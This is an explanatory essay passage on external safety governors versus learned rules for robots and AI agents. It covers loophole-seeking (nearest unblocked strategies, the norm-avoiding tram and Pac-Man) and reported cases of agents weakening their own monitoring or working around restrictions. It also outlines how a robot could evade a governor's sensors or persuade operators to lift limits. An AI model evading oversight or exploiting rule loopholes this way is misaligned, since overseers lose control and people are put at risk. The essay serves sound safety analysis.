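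For the delivery robot described at the start, the shortcut through the server room was worth 8.1 points and the corridor 6.6. Suppose there is also a four-step route, worth 7.3, through a laboratory where people handle acid. When the governor blocks the server room, the robot goes through the laboratory because that route scores higher than the corridor. It can do this without ill will or any understanding of the rule. If the managers then ban the laboratory, the robot will take the next shortcut, since each ban covers only the places somebody has thought of.

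The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at finding options, which is why Yudkowsky's argument concerns very capable AI. It also depends on how the rule is written. A safety filter for a robot arm is designed to pick the nearest unblocked command, and this is harmless because its condition covers every command that would bring the arm too close. Auto GCAS likewise covers every way of flying into the mapped ground. Rules that name particular actions or objects are much easier to get around, since a guardrail that blocks fetching a knife may still allow fetching a screwdriver.

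*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem that already arises with simple learners. In *norm avoidance*, an agent obeys the wording of a norm but defeats its purpose by exploiting a loophole. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives the example of a driverless tram that must keep to the speed limit unless it is running late. The tram waits at a stop to collect more passengers, which earns it more reward, and then speeds to make up the time. In a Pac-Man example, the rule lets Pac-Man eat an orange ghost in self-defence when the two are next to each other, so Pac-Man benefits from deliberately moving next to orange ghosts.

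A governor that checks each action against the rule would let the tram speed, because by then the tram really is late. Training an agent with penalties based on the same rule would leave the same loophole, because the agent wouldn't be penalized for speeding then either.

Alcaraz's remedy is to track who caused the exception. An agent counts as responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. A responsible agent should avoid using the exception, unless the agent triggered it while pursuing another legitimate goal. Even when the exception has an outside cause, such as an obstacle on the road, the agent should take a route that obeys the original norm if such a route exists.

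Alcaraz tested this on six small decision problems in which no outcome depended on chance. The policy with the highest reward behaved correctly in only one, where an obstacle blocked the road and the car had to drive on the pavement to reach its destination. Three versions of the remedy behaved correctly in four, five and six of the problems. The two better versions need a designer to mark which outcomes count as legitimate goals. Alcaraz chose both the problems and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that the method matches the definition but doesn't show that it would catch unanticipated loopholes. The remedy doesn't cover cases where two agents trigger exceptions for each other.

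### Why learned goals are hard to trust

An agent that cared about the purpose of a rule would have no reason to look for loopholes in it. A tram that valued its passengers' safety wouldn't make itself late so that it could speed. This is the best argument for putting the restriction inside the agent, because no external governor can fully replace that concern for the rule's purpose.

It is hard to tell whether an agent has learned the right goal. Alcaraz notes that learning by trial and error doesn't guarantee what the system has learned. A tram whose goal is safety and one that avoids speeding only because it brings no reward will behave identically until speeding is rewarded. Learning from human examples doesn't solve this. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, notes that nobody has proposed a way to verify that such examples depict ethical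 behaviour, and that if the learned values are faulty, it may be impossible to trace the fault by examining the policy.

Testing gives only limited assurance that an agent will follow its rules. If an agent breaks no rule in 1,000 test games, its violation rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Kim and colleagues add that real-world data rarely contain catastrophic failures, so training covers the most important cases least well.

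Like a learned goal, an external governor may fail in a new situation, because its model or sensors may fail there. But engineers can often list in advance what a governor needs to work, such as a certain braking distance or a correct map, and check those things separately, while nobody can yet write a comparable list for a learned goal.

### Can a robot get round its governor?

Software agents have already got around restrictions. In October 2026, OpenAI said that in two recent cases its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction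 instead of stopping.

These agents could run commands or use websites, so they had many ways to act on the systems around them. The core controller of a factory arm can usually only propose movements. If the governor runs on separate hardware and accepts only those proposals, the controller has no command that would switch the governor off. None of the eight cases involves a robot that tampered with its governor.

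A robot can still learn to get around a governor that runs on separate hardware, because it moves about in the same world as the governor's sensors. It could learn to work behind a stack of boxes, where the laser scanner can't detect people, because the governor never slows it down there. The robot wouldn't need to plan this. If it keeps learning while the governor is on, trial and error will favour any place or movement that the governor fails to react to. Engineers can reduce this risk by freezing the policy before the robot starts work and by putting the sensors where the robot can't block them.

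A robot directed by a language model may have more ways to get around its governor. If the model can write files, install software or change settings on the robot's computer, it is in much the same position as the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the governor needs protection from it as well as from hackers. A model that talks to its operator could also persuade them to lift a restriction. Even a governor that no controller can reach doesn't solve the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy, because the robot can exploit a gap in the rule without touching the governor.

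### Changing a rule, auditing it and assigning responsibility

Changing a rule usually takes less work when the rule is outside the agent. In the larger Pac-Man maze, Neufeld added permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The supervised agent ate 0.83 blue ghosts a game and no orange ones, and its policy needed no new training because it had never learned the ban. The agent that learned from penalties went on avoiding both colours. Its software counted nearby ghosts but didn't record their colours, so it couldn't learn the new rule until Neufeld changed what it could observe.

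Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that their first normative restraining bolts need retraining whenever the norms change, which is part of the reason for their later version with separate values for each norm. Changing an outside rule can also take work. Engineers may have to recompute a shield, which can take hours. If a policy was trained with its filter on, it has adapted to the old rule, so a new rule brings back the mismatch that this training was meant to remove.

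An outside rule is also easier to audit, because an auditor can read it and the governor can record which norm blocked an action. But the auditor has to check the norms together. In an example from Neufeld's 2024 paper, one norm forbids violating a patient's privacy, and under another, opening a certain file counts as doing so. Neither norm on its own forbids opening the file. With a learned rule, the auditor can read the penalties the developers used, but has to test the agent to find out what it learned from them.

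A governor's records can help assign responsibility after an accident. Suppose a robot arm hits someone. If the records show that the governor ordered a stop, investigators can look for a fault in the brakes. If the governor permitted the movement, they can check whether its sensors missed the person or its rule let the arm get too close. Different companies may have supplied these parts and may blame each other, but investigators can tell the faults apart. When the rule exists only as part of a learned policy, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, but it may be impossible to establish which part of the training went wrong.

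Records of single decisions can still mislead. After a crash, the speeding tram's log would show that the tram was late and that the rule therefore allowed it to speed. To discover that the tram had made itself late, investigators would need records from the previous stop and some way to work out what would have happened if it had left on time.
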